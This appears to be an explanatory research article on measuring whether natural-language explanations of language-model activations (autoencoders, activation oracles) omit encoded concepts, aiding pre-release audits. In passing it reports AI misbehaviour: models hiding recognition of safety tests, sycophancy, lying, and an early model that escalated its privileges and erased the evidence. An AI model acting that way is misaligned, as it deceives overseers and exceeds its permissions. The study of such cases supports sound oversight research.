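# Testing whether natural-language explanations of a model's activations leave out concepts

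## How natural-language explanations of activations are produced

A language model such as Claude or Qwen computes with long lists of numbers, called activations, and nobody can tell what they represent just by looking at them. Researchers have therefore trained other language models to translate the activations from one point in the computation into English. The two main designs are the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which produces a free-form description, and the activation oracle, which answers a question about the activations. Either can produce fluent text that leaves out information the activations contain.

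Auditors who examine a model before its release use these tools to find what it represents but never states. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a model that registers that it is in a safety test but does not mention it. If the explanation doesn't mention this either, an auditor or a regulator may treat the result as clean, even though the tool may have left the point out. Šekrst and Geld (2026) warn against this reading in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*.

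### Activations and what they encode

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector called an embedding, typically a list of several thousand numbers. A series of layers then updates the vector at every position, and each layer can bring in information from earlier positions but not later ones. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. A model with 36 layers therefore produces 36,000 activations when it processes a transcript of 1,000 tokens, and a standard NLA explains one of them at a time.

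An activation encodes a concept if someone who knew how to read the vector could tell from it whether the concept applies. In the simplest case, the concept corresponds to a direction, and activations that point further in that direction come from contexts where the concept is present. The text does not have to mention the concept. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An internal feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin", although the question never mentions Texas. When the researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". One vector encodes many concepts, and a common hypothesis is that there are more concepts than the vector has dimensions, so their directions overlap.

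Tests of newer tools for reading activations often involve two older ones, probes and sparse autoencoders. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that a researcher fits on labelled examples to read one property from activations. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. A person or a model then has to name each direction by looking at the texts that activate it most. A probe covers only the property that someone thought to label, and a dictionary can have gaps that are hard to predict. Free-text explanations could avoid both limits, because English has words for most concepts.

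### The natural language autoencoder

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA). Slava Chalnev independently developed a closely related method. An NLA consists of two language models: a verbalizer that turns an activation into text, and a reconstructor that turns the text back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the reconstructed activation is close to the original. Both models have the same architecture as the target model, the model whose activations need explaining. The target model stays unchanged throughout.

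The target model processes a text, and the researcher takes the activation $h$ at one layer and one token position and rescales it to length 1. For the three Claude models in the paper, the layer was two-thirds of the way through the network. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that requests four or five text snippets about a vector, with a special token where the vector belongs. The program replaces that token's embedding with $h$ times a constant, so the activation enters the verbalizer where a word normally would. The verbalizer then generates text by sampling each token from its predicted probabilities at temperature 1. Two runs on the same activation therefore usually produce different texts, and a concept missing from one may appear in the other.

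The reconstructor receives only the explanation $z$, not the activation. It is a copy of the target model without the layers above the chosen one. It processes $z$ inside a short fixed prompt, and a learned affine map (multiplication by a matrix, plus a constant vector) converts its state at the last token into the reconstruction $\hat h$. Šekrst and Geld explain that the map is there because a model's state just after processing a description lies in a different region of the space from a model's state in the middle of the original text.

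Training minimises the squared distance between the two vectors, averaged over activations and over the texts that the verbalizer samples for each:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\,\|h - \hat h(z)\|^2\,\right]$$

When both vectors have length 1, the squared distance between them equals $2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. The score is therefore a cosine, as Denamganaï (2026) notes in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. It depends only on direction, so it does not measure any information that an activation's length might carry.

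Papers usually report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which sets the loss against the error of a system that ignores its input and always returns the mean activation $\bar h$:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2}$$

An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than that constant guess, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect. If the constant guess has an average squared error of 0.5, an FVE of 0.7 corresponds to an average squared error of 0.15, or an average cosine of 0.925 between original and reconstruction. FVE is averaged over a set of activations, so it can't be used to judge a single sentence of an explanation.

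### Warm start and reinforcement learning

Minimising this loss with two raw copies of the target model does not work well. The verbalizer has not been trained to take a mid-network activation in place of a word, so it produces nonsense, and in some early runs Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw the text degenerate into gibberish while the FVE went up. They therefore begin with a warm start, which is ordinary supervised training on summaries by another model. They cut texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 name the 4 to 5 features that a language model would rely on most to predict what comes next. The prompt allows 150 to 200 words in total and specifies that the features be in order of importance, with a last one about the very end of the snippet. This ordering causes problems when someone later truncates the text. For a passage on a purge in sixteenth-century Korea that breaks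 off inside the name of a chronicle, the summary covers the half-finished name, the day-by-day narrative, the formal register and the repeated use of quoted speech. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse.

Opus 4.5 is given the text but not the activation, so these summaries are guesses at what the activation contains. The feature types suggested in the prompt range from an unclosed bracket to genre and narrative momentum, but none concerns the target model's own goals or its beliefs about the user. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

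The warm start typically yields an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. The second phase, reinforcement learning, no longer uses the summaries. For each activation, the verbalizer samples a group of candidate texts, the reconstructor rebuilds a vector from each, and each text receives a reward of $-\|h - \hat h(z)\|^2$. The training algorithm (GRPO, for the open models) then raises the probability of texts that scored better than the rest of their group. The reconstructor meanwhile takes a regression step on the same batch. A penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, keeps the verbalizer's wording close to that of the warm start. Together, the warm start and the penalty keep the text readable.

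The finished NLAs reach an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. FVE rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain takes more steps than the last. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on sixteen H100 processors. Other groups get similar final values. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three open models and got about 0.75. Starting values vary more. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a smaller replication on Qwen2.5-7B, reported 0.61 after the warm start and 0.70 at the end. Even a good NLA therefore leaves a fifth or more of the variance unexplained. That variance could include missing concepts, but FVE does not show which ones.

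In one example from the original paper, the prompt contains the first line of a couplet, in which a man sees a carrot and grabs it. At the line break, before Claude Opus 4.6 has written any of the second line, the explanation describes playful children's verse with a punchline about a rabbit to come. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit vocabulary in the explanation to mouse vocabulary, rebuilt a vector from each version and added the difference to the target model's activation. The intervention succeeded about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes, so the explanation captured something that the model used. The same explanation also includes a quoted line about a white jacket that is not in the prompt.

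### A small budget and no reward for completeness

The explanation has to fit in fewer than 500 tokens. Without that cap, the verbalizer could copy out the whole input, but the cap also forces it to select what to include. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* demonstrates this selection under a tighter limit of 150 tokens. In its experiment, one sentence, Cato's demand for the destruction of Carthage, was appended to every warm-start summary, and a check confirmed that the verbalizer had learned to add it to every explanation. Fewer than 100 iterations of reinforcement learning removed it completely. According to the paper, the sentence used up tokens without helping the reconstructor, so training replaced it with words that vary with the activation. The same pressure presumably acts on a true statement that uses ten tokens and barely changes the reconstructed vector.

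The loss also doesn't require the text to be true, or even, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, to bear any semantic relation to the activation. The Carthage study tested this by training an NLA with warm-start summaries in which Claude had to make every statement false. The resulting NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for the normal one, although a Claude judge rated 99.3% of its statements implausible. Part of the reason may be that even the false summaries almost always quoted the last words of the snippet correctly, and reconstruction depends heavily on those words. The study used one small model and a fifth of the usual training documents, so the exact figures may not carry over, but it does show that an NLA can reconstruct activations well from false text.

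The loss does not require an explanation to be complete. It compares the rebuilt vector with a single target and, as Denamganaï observes, never compares that target with other candidates that a good description should rule out. Lek and colleagues add that, even with the best possible reconstructor, the expected loss depends only on the average of the activations compatible with a text, so a more informative text gets no extra reward if it leaves that average unchanged. A verbalizer can therefore leave out a distinction that an auditor would want without lowering its reward.

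In a later variant, described in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B and, for a final 50 iterations, added a judge model that rewards verifiably true claims and penalises verifiably false ones. Accuracy rose substantially, but when they used the judge throughout training, the explanations became vague and hedged. The judge can assess the claims in an explanation, but it has no list of claims the explanation should include.

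### Activation oracles

An activation oracle starts from a question. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, presented the design in December 2025 as a generalist version of an earlier task, LatentQA, in which a model answers questions about activations. The oracle is again a copy of the target model, this time with a small set of additional trained weights (LoRA adapters). Its prompt contains the number of the layer, one placeholder token for each activation, and a question in plain English. After the oracle's second layer, the program adds each activation $v$ to the oracle's own vector $h$ at the placeholder, rescaled so that the two match in length:

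$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

An NLA replaces a vector at the network's input, whereas an oracle adds to a vector that the network has already begun processing. This difference seems to matter. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) report that every oracle they trained on Qwen3-8B with the NLA's injection method did significantly worse, though they ran no formal comparison. An oracle can also take a sequence of activations at once, while the standard NLA takes only one.

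The oracle is trained on questions with known answers, about a million in the original recipe, rather than with a reconstructor. Some concern the system prompt, the standing instruction behind a conversation, such as what the assistant's tone is. Others are yes-or-no questions from seven existing classification datasets, such as whether a review is positive. The rest require the oracle to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations, which needs no labels and can use any text.

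The best-known demonstration uses models that play Taboo, each fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without stating it. Karvonen and colleagues fed these models' activations into the oracle and asked it for the word. On the Gemma-2-9B versions, the oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

An NLA describes an activation without being asked about a particular concept. What appears in its four or five snippets depends on patterns learned during the warm start and on what the reconstructor could use, so an omitted concept may be absent from the activation or may have been left out to make room for others. Asking an oracle about a concept directly removes the problem of limited space, but the question also supplies a hint. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues illustrate this with a model that answered an English prompt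 in Russian. If an auditor asks an oracle whether the model represented the user as Russian, the oracle can produce a plausible answer from the question alone, while an NLA that mentions Russian unprompted had no such cue. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles frequently answer even when confidence is low, because they were never trained to express uncertainty.

An oracle's "No" is weak evidence that a concept is absent, partly because some oracles tend to give that answer by default. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles based on Qwen do this whatever the question. On a test for sycophancy, the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50, the level expected by chance. But when they measured how strongly it favoured "Yes" over "No", it ranked a sycophantic case above a non-sycophantic one 83% of the time, so it had information about sycophancy that its answers didn't reflect. Simple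 rephrasings of a question also shifted scores by about 10% in either direction for the oracles that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained.

The two tools overlap. Karvonen and colleagues also gave their oracle an open-ended request to describe what was happening in the text, so it chose what to mention, much as an NLA does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned NLA verbalizers into oracles by training them further on questions. With either tool, a concept can be present in an activation even if the tool can't put it into words. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) calls an oracle's ability to verbalize a concept "AO-verbalizability". The Taboo oracle misses the secret word 79% of the time, and a wrong answer alone doesn't show whether the word was absent from the activations or the oracle failed to read it.

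## What counts as omitting a concept

An explanation omits a concept when the activation encodes the concept and the text does not convey it. A tester therefore has to establish both whether the activation encodes the concept and whether the explanation conveys it, which gives four possible outcomes:

| | The explanation conveys the concept | The explanation does not convey it |
|---|---|---|
| **The activation encodes the concept** | Correct mention | Omission |
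| **The activation does not encode it** | False mention | Correct silence |

### Omission rate and false-mention rate

Each row of the table has its own error rate:

$$\text{omission rate} = P(\text{not mentioned} \mid \text{encoded})$$

$$\text{false-mention rate} = P(\text{mentioned} \mid \text{not encoded})$$

Suppose a tester has 100 activations that encode the model's suspicion that it is being tested, and 100 that do not. If the explanations mention the suspicion for 30 of the activations that encode it and for 5 of those that don't, the omission rate is 70% and the false-mention rate is 5%.

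Neither the omission rate nor the false-mention rate means much alone, because an explainer can get a perfect score on either one without using the activation. An explainer that lists every concept in the dictionary has an omission rate of 0% and a false-mention rate of 100%. One that returns an empty text has an omission rate of 100% and a false-mention rate of 0%. One that ignores the activation and mentions the concept in a random 40% of its explanations has an omission rate of 60% and a false-mention rate of 40%. The two rates add up to 100% for any explainer that ignores the activation. A guess-corrected mention rate uses both to remove the credit for such guessing.

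Training can push a real tool towards either extreme. When Bazzani and Mossing penalised NLAs for false claims throughout training, the NLAs drifted towards saying nothing. Reconstruction training seems to push the other way. Lek and colleagues tested four released NLAs by having a judge model compare each claim with the source text. For each NLA, the judge model rated more than 75% of the claims as contradicted or unsupported by the text.

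That 75% is a share of the claims made, so it is not a false-mention rate. If an explanation makes eight claims, six of them false, and the tester's list holds 1,000 concepts that the activation does not encode, the false-mention rate is 0.6%. An audit that starts from the claims in the text also cannot find omissions, because finding one requires starting from a concept and then looking for it in the text. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) sorts claims by whether they are true and whether the reconstruction depends on them. This also gives four cells, but they contain only claims that the explanation makes.

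### Storage gaps and readout gaps

An explanation omits a fact from the input when the activation encodes that fact but the verbalizer doesn't state it. This is a readout gap. If the activation doesn't encode the fact, the gap is a storage gap, and the verbalizer is correct to leave the fact out.

Dingeto, who uses these terms, built synthetic texts that make the difference easy to see. Each text fills the slots of a fixed template. An activation can't encode a slot that comes later in the text, and it may have retained or lost the information from an earlier one. In one set of texts, the verbalizer stated some slots correctly 15–26% of the time, while a probe could decode them 55–72% of the time, so there was also a readout gap.

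A tester who takes concepts from the input and counts every one missing from the explanation as an omission will blame the verbalizer for leaving out concepts that the activation never stored. Denamganaï separates what the transcript settles from what the activation settles. An activation settles a statement if the statement is true of every run of the model that would produce that activation. If a conversation about trademarks and one about copyright led to identical activations, the activation would not settle which the user had asked about. An activation may also settle things that the transcript leaves open, such as what the model plans to do. Denamganaï considers these the most important for oversight, but a list of concepts drawn from the input will leave them out.

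Taken literally, this definition would count nearly every detail of the input as encoded, because two different inputs rarely produce exactly the same several thousand numbers. A usable test has to measure what a reader of limited power can recover, and that depends on the reader. Dingeto found that, on activations from Qwen2.5-7B, a probe recovered specific facts about a third as well as the general topic (roughly 6% against 18%, corrected for chance), and concluded that the specifics are largely absent. But the model's own output layer did pick up such specifics when predicting the next token. The same missing fact can therefore look like a storage gap or a readout gap, depending on which reader is used.

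The result also depends on which activation the tester chose. For six of the Taboo models, Bazzani and Mossing's baseline NLA revealed the secret word more reliably from an early layer than from layer 24, the layer it was trained on. An explanation of the layer-24 activation may be right to leave out the word, even though the model represents it elsewhere. An auditor who wants to know about the model as a whole has missed the word either way.

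Bazzani and Mossing list three reasons why useful information may be missing from an explanation: it is not in the activation, training does not reward the NLA for reporting it, or the NLA has not yet learned to report it. The first is a storage gap. The other two are readout gaps, and they need different remedies.

### How specific a mention has to be

Concepts can be narrow or broad. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) gives examples ranging from words starting with "anti-" to legal terminology. Suppose an activation encodes King Jungjong, who ruled Korea from 1506 to 1544, and the explanation describes a text about Korean history. The explanation conveys "Korean history" but not the king. An explanation that named Jungjong would convey both, at least to a reader who knows who he was.

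Because this entailment runs in only one direction, the choice of level affects the omission rate. Among activations that encode the king, every explanation that conveys him also conveys Korean history, so the omission rate for Korean history can't be higher than the rate for the king. A tester can therefore lower the measured rate by asking about a broader concept. An overly general explanation can still convey a broad concept, and Feldhus and Kopf note that language models often produce overly general descriptions when asked to explain a model's components.

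The level also affects whether a mention is false. In an example from Lek and colleagues, the source text states that Jonn Hart is the stage name of a man whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation gives his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. The explanation mentions the concept correctly if the concept is "a person's real name". If the concept is the name itself, the explanation contains three false mentions and, if the activation encodes the right name, an omission.

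One way to set the level is to specify the alternative that the explanation must rule out. Lek and colleagues compare "Alice lent Bob a book" with "Bob lent Alice a book". They give a judge model only an explanation and ask it who lent the book. The score is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability the judge assigns to the correct answer after reading the matching explanation and the probability it assigns to that answer after reading the explanation of the other sentence. An explanation that mentions only that a book was lent scores zero, while one that also identifies the lender and the borrower scores above zero.

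Denamganaï gives a more general treatment. Let $A(h)$ be the set of accounts that are true of activation $h$, and let $E(c)$ be the set of activations of which account $c$ is true. If an account belongs to $A(h)$, so does everything it entails, down to empty statements such as "the model is processing text". A test that accepts any true account can therefore, as Denamganaï puts it, "be won by saying nothing". To exclude this, he defines the informativeness of an account as

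$$I(c) = -\log \mu(c), \qquad \mu(c) = P_{h}\left[\,h \in E(c)\,\right]$$

where $\mu(c)$ is the share of activations that the account fits. An empty statement fits all of them, so its informativeness is $-\log 1 = 0$. If "Korean history" fitted one activation in 1,000 and "King Jungjong" one in 100,000, then with logarithms to base 2 they would be worth about 10 and 17 bits. The values of independent statements add up. The design goal for a verbalizer, on this account, is to choose the most informative member of $A(h)$.

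This definition handles empty statements well, but it measures how rare a statement is, not how much it matters. An exact quotation of the last six words of the input fits almost no other activation, so it scores very highly. "The model suspects a test" might fit one activation in 50, which scores less than 6 bits. A verbalizer with limited space could maximise informativeness by quoting the input and leaving out the suspicion. The score also depends on the collection of activations. If they all come from conversations where the model suspects a test, the same statement scores zero. Nobody has a list of the members of $A(h)$ for an ordinary activation, which Anthropic gives as the reason for scoring explanations by reconstruction.

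### Whether an omission makes an explanation unfaithful

$A(h)$ contains far more accounts than any text can include, so every explanation omits something true. Researchers who study chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, disagree about whether such omissions make an explanation unfaithful, meaning that it misrepresents how the model reached its answer.

In a common test, researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain option. If the model switches to that option and its reasoning doesn't mention the hint, they call the reasoning unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reproduced this result on three small models, and at least 80% of cases failed the test in every setting. They argue that the label is wrong because a model spreads its computation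 over many components and a linear narrative has to compress it, so a missing hint may only mean that the narrative is incomplete.

Zaman and Srivastava support this by sampling the reasoning for each question many times and estimating the chance that at least one of $k$ samples mentions the hint. For the professor hint, that chance was close to 0.9 with 16 samples for Gemma-3-4B but stayed below 0.5 for the two Llama models. For hints hidden in metadata or in a pattern of black squares, more samples made little difference for any of the three models. They take a chance that rises with more samples as a sign of incompleteness, and one that stays flat as a sign of real unfaithfulness. They also gave the models the question without the hint, along with reasoning that had been generated with the hint present but didn't mention it. The hinted answer became more likely, so the reasoning carried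 part of the hint's influence without stating the hint.

The sampling result is less reassuring for an auditor than it seems. If each sample had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 samples would contain at least one mention about 89% of the time, but an auditor who read a single sample would miss the hint 87% of the time. The rates are also uncertain, because the judge model that detected mentions had a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. The experiment on the influence of the reasoning doesn't apply to NLAs, because a model reads its own chain of thought before it answers, while the target model never reads the NLA's explanation. The argument from compression does apply, since a few hundred tokens can't convey everything in a vector of several thousand numbers.

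The opposing argument is based on the purpose of an audit. The usual advice is to treat NLA explanations as hypotheses and check them by other methods, but Šekrst and Geld object that the behaviours auditors most want to catch are those with no independent check. Omissions make this problem worse because, unlike false mentions, they don't give the auditor a hypothesis to test and discard.

Bazzani and Mossing describe an investigation in which an omission would have mattered. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview devised an exploit to gain higher system privileges and then removed the evidence. The NLA explanations described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. An explanation that mentioned only file-deletion commands might have been shorter and equally true of those activations, but the investigators would have learned nothing about the concealment.

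Much of the disagreement is about what the word "faithful" covers. Šekrst and Geld call an explanation faithful if the role it attributes to an internal state is the role that state actually plays. The explanation about deleting files attributes no role to the concealment, so it could meet this definition. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, separates faithfulness from utility, which is whether an explanation helps its users achieve their goal. In these terms, an explanation can be faithful in every sentence and still have no utility for an audit. Reporting incompleteness as a separate fault, as Zaman and Srivastava propose, is clearer, but it does not make the fault minor.

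Work on an older kind of explanation, in which a tool highlights the words in the input that mattered for a prediction, already scored the two faults separately. DeYoung and colleagues introduced the scores with the benchmark *ERASER* (2019), and *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) later extended them to explanations in free text. Let $m(x)$ be the model's confidence in its answer given the full input $x$, and let $r$ be the highlighted words:

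$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r)$$

Good highlights have a low sufficiency score, because the model stays confident when it sees only those words. They also have a high comprehensiveness score, because the model's confidence drops when those words are removed. If comprehensiveness is low, the remaining words still support the answer, so the highlights have left out something the model can use. Reconstruction training for an NLA corresponds to sufficiency, but nothing in it corresponds to comprehensiveness.

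Highlighting the whole input gives a perfect sufficiency score of 0 and usually a high comprehensiveness score, so a tester has to limit the number of highlighted words. Developers can also game these scores. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) does this to *ERASER*'s scores by giving the model a wrapper that detects whether the input is full or partial. On one dataset, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness score of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65 without changing the model's accuracy on the task.

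### Purpose and budget

An omission rate is therefore only meaningful for a stated purpose and budget. The purpose determines which concepts are on the list and how specific a mention has to be. For an audit of test awareness, "the model treats the prompt as artificial" may be too vague, while a summary for someone who sorts transcripts by topic could leave test awareness out. The budget covers the length of each explanation, the number of samples and the number of activations that the auditor will read. The budget need not be a single value. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) studies the trade-off between conciseness and completeness across 75 models and proposes a score that covers explanations at several levels of detail.

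An NLA's token limit can make some omissions unavoidable, which is rarely true of an activation oracle. Suppose an auditor lists 40 concepts, all encoded in an activation, and each takes ten tokens to state. A 150-token explanation has room for 15, so even a perfect verbalizer would omit 62.5% of them, and a measured omission rate of 70% would be close to the best possible. With a 400-token limit, all 40 concepts would fit, and the same 70% would be a serious failure of the verbalizer.

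## Showing that the concept is in the activation

An omission rate is evidence of a flaw in a verbalizer only if the activations encode the concepts on the tester's list, and evidence that they do is always indirect. The weakest kind is an inference from the input text, and the strongest is an experiment showing that removing the concept from the model changes the model's behaviour.

### What the input suggests

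The easiest approach is to pick a text from which the concept follows and assume that the model's activations encode it. Bazzani and Mossing start this way in their tests of latent knowledge. They use 901 blog posts by authors from three age groups, 996 prose excerpts from three periods between 1700 and 1920, and 849 English essays by writers with nine different first languages. They chose attributes that should help a model predict the next token, and they removed documents that state or directly imply the attribute. None of this guarantees that an activation encodes the attribute. Even Claude Opus 4.8, reading the text itself, was much worse at inferring a blogger's age than a book's period or a writer's first language. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that Qwen3-8B's activations may hold little information about age, in which case an explanation that doesn't mention age is correct.

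A correct mention of a concept is easier to interpret than an omission. For almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen3-8B identified the attribute more accurately from NLA explanations than from the document. The verbalizer had received only activations, so at least some of them must have contained the information. An omission doesn't show whether the concept was in the activation.

Asking the target model about a concept isn't enough to show that the concept was in the activation. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after a task, Opus 4.6 recognised that it had been in a test 45.5% of the time, against 12.5% for Opus 4.5, yet it raised the subject unprompted less often (2.3% against 11.0%). The later answers show that the model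 can recognise a test when asked, but because the question changes the input, they don't show that the activations during the task encoded this. Such evidence can justify putting a concept on the list, but not counting its absence from an explanation as an omission.

### Probes and control tasks

A probe tests the activations themselves. The tester fits it on some of the labelled activations and scores it on the rest. A common score is the AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

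A probe's accuracy on its training examples doesn't show that the concept is in the activation, because an activation has so many components. The probe in *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) has 8,192 inputs and only 100 examples, so it will fit its training data perfectly whether or not there is any signal. The study therefore scored the probe only on held-out examples. It also shuffled the labels and reran the whole procedure 200 times per layer to measure how well the probe scores when the labels are meaningless.

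Shuffled labels don't reveal whether the probe has read the concept from the activation or has learned to work it out from something simpler. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. Their real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. In the control task, each distinct word gets a random label from the same set and keeps it in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help with these labels, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

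$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe on activations from ELMo, an early language model, scored 97.2% on part-of-speech tagging and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The network's tagging accuracy is poor evidence about ELMo, because the network could learn almost any labelling of the words. Dropout, the usual way to restrain such probes, did not help consistently. Shrinking the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy.

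The control has to hold fixed any shortcut the probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) fits probes to predict whether patching (copying an activation from one run of a model into another) will succeed. Patches from early in a chain of thought succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. All 50 of the main probes beat controls in which the real labels were shuffled among activations at the same position, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The equivalent in an omission test would be to shuffle labels among texts on the same topic.

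But low selectivity doesn't prove that the concept is absent. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model, and it scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, though another test in the same paper gave a conflicting result. The random labels depend on the word, and activations usually encode the word, so activations can help the probe predict these labels. The measure assumes that they can't.

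### How a probe can overstate presence

A probe may also detect a property that accompanies the concept in the training texts rather than the concept itself. In one evaluation reported in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), most earlier lie-detection probes reached an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94. In another, which separated truth from compliance with instructions, all but one of them fell below chance, probably because they had learned to detect compliance. A tester who used such a probe to decide when a model is lying would fault the verbalizer's explanations for omitting lies that the activations never encoded.

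Better negative examples reduce this risk. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) studies whether models still represent a concept after being told not to mention it. Its negative examples come from prompts that resemble the positive ones in meaning but leave the concept out, and it discards responses in which the model named the forbidden concept.

A tester can also compare the probe with a classifier that sees only the text. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, fitted probes to tell whether a user's request needs outside information, further processing or an action that changes something. The probes got all three labels right for 92.5% to 94.8% of 920 test requests, some from five subject areas reserved for testing. The researchers then wrote 220 requests with misleading wording. One mentions a report titled "Current Stock", which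 suggests a live inventory check, although the request already contains the number the user wants. On these requests, the probes beat the best classifier based on words or sentence embeddings by 20 to 24 percentage points, so the activations encode more than the surface vocabulary.

Held-out examples have to be independent of the training examples, and this is easy to get wrong. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), a probe scored close to 1.0 in a control condition that should have been uninformative, because some activations were exact or near copies of each other and the random split had put copies in both the training and the test data. Keeping all copies in the same fold (a portion of the data that is held out together) removed the leak. Dingeto had a related problem with a control meant to score each probe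 against an activation from a different document. Shifting the data by one row often landed on another position in the same document, so the control scored 0.163, above chance. Shifting by half the dataset brought the score back to chance.

The probe in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) passes these checks. It detects errors in reasoning, and its AUROC changed by no more than 0.003 for any of five models when all variants of a problem had to stay in the same fold. It also detected a type of error that was missing from its training data. Such results support the claim that a simple probe can recover the concept from the activations, so it is reasonable to expect a verbalizer, which is a full language model, to recover it too.

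### How a probe can understate presence

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activation's components, so it misses concepts that no weighted sum can separate. Suppose two components have the same sign when the concept is present and opposite signs when it is absent. Neither component is informative alone, and a linear probe on both performs at chance, although a small neural network could detect the concept easily. A more powerful probe would find the concept, but Hewitt and Liang's results show that such probes are less selective.

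Dingeto compared two ways of reading the same Qwen2.5-7B activations, using 316 false claims by a released NLA for which the correct word was known. One method was a trained linear probe. The other was a vocabulary readout, often called the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to an intermediate activation and lists the highest-scoring words. At the layer that the NLA reads, the probe ranked 4.7% of the correct words in its top 50, compared with 0.6% for the vocabulary readout. At layer 27, the figures were 6.0% for the probe and 10.1% for the readout. A tester who used only the probe would have missed some of what the model had available at layer 27.

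A probe can also go out of date when the target model is trained further. Dingeto found that probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps, even though the information was still in the activations. An affine map between the old and new activations restored the probes' performance in all nine cases. A tester should therefore fit a new probe for every version of the model.

Donnelly and colleagues built a model that makes failed readings easier to examine. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer when it recognises a test, and not to mention this recognition in its reasoning. With a system prompt that identifies it as a model with this habit, it added the sign to 99.7% of its answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and to 14.8% of its answers in ordinary user conversations. Ten linear probes, 22 readouts in vocabulary space and a set of activation oracles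 all failed to predict the sign reliably from earlier activations. The researchers built all of these methods on the original model so that none could learn what the sign meant. The methods may have missed an encoding, or the recognition may have come after the activations they read, so neither the sign nor the failed predictions show whether the concept was present at a particular position.

### Injecting a concept vector

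A tester who can change the model's activations can put the concept there. For each of 58 concepts, Bazzani and Mossing had Claude Opus 4.8 write 64 pairs of passages and used the contrast between the resulting activations as a direction $v$ for the concept. While Qwen3-8B reads a random web document, they add this direction at every position of layer 12:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, m\, v$$

Here $v$ has length 1, $m$ is the median length of an activation at that layer, and $\alpha$ is the strength, normally 1. The model then finishes its computation, the NLA describes the resulting activation, and a judge model decides whether the description refers to the concept. Bazzani and Mossing repeat this for 48 documents. The documents have no special connection with the concept, so a verbalizer that only recovered their text would rarely mention the concept.

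The vector has to represent the concept it is labeled with. Bazzani and Mossing tried several layers and chose layer 12 because steering there was the most coherent and effective. They also excluded the concept of xylophones, because its vector did not make Qwen talk about xylophones. Otherwise, they might have counted it as an omission when the NLA correctly did not mention a concept that was absent from the activation. The later layers can also weaken or transform the vector before the NLA reads it, and the baseline NLA reported injected concepts more reliably from layers 12 and 18 than from layer 24.

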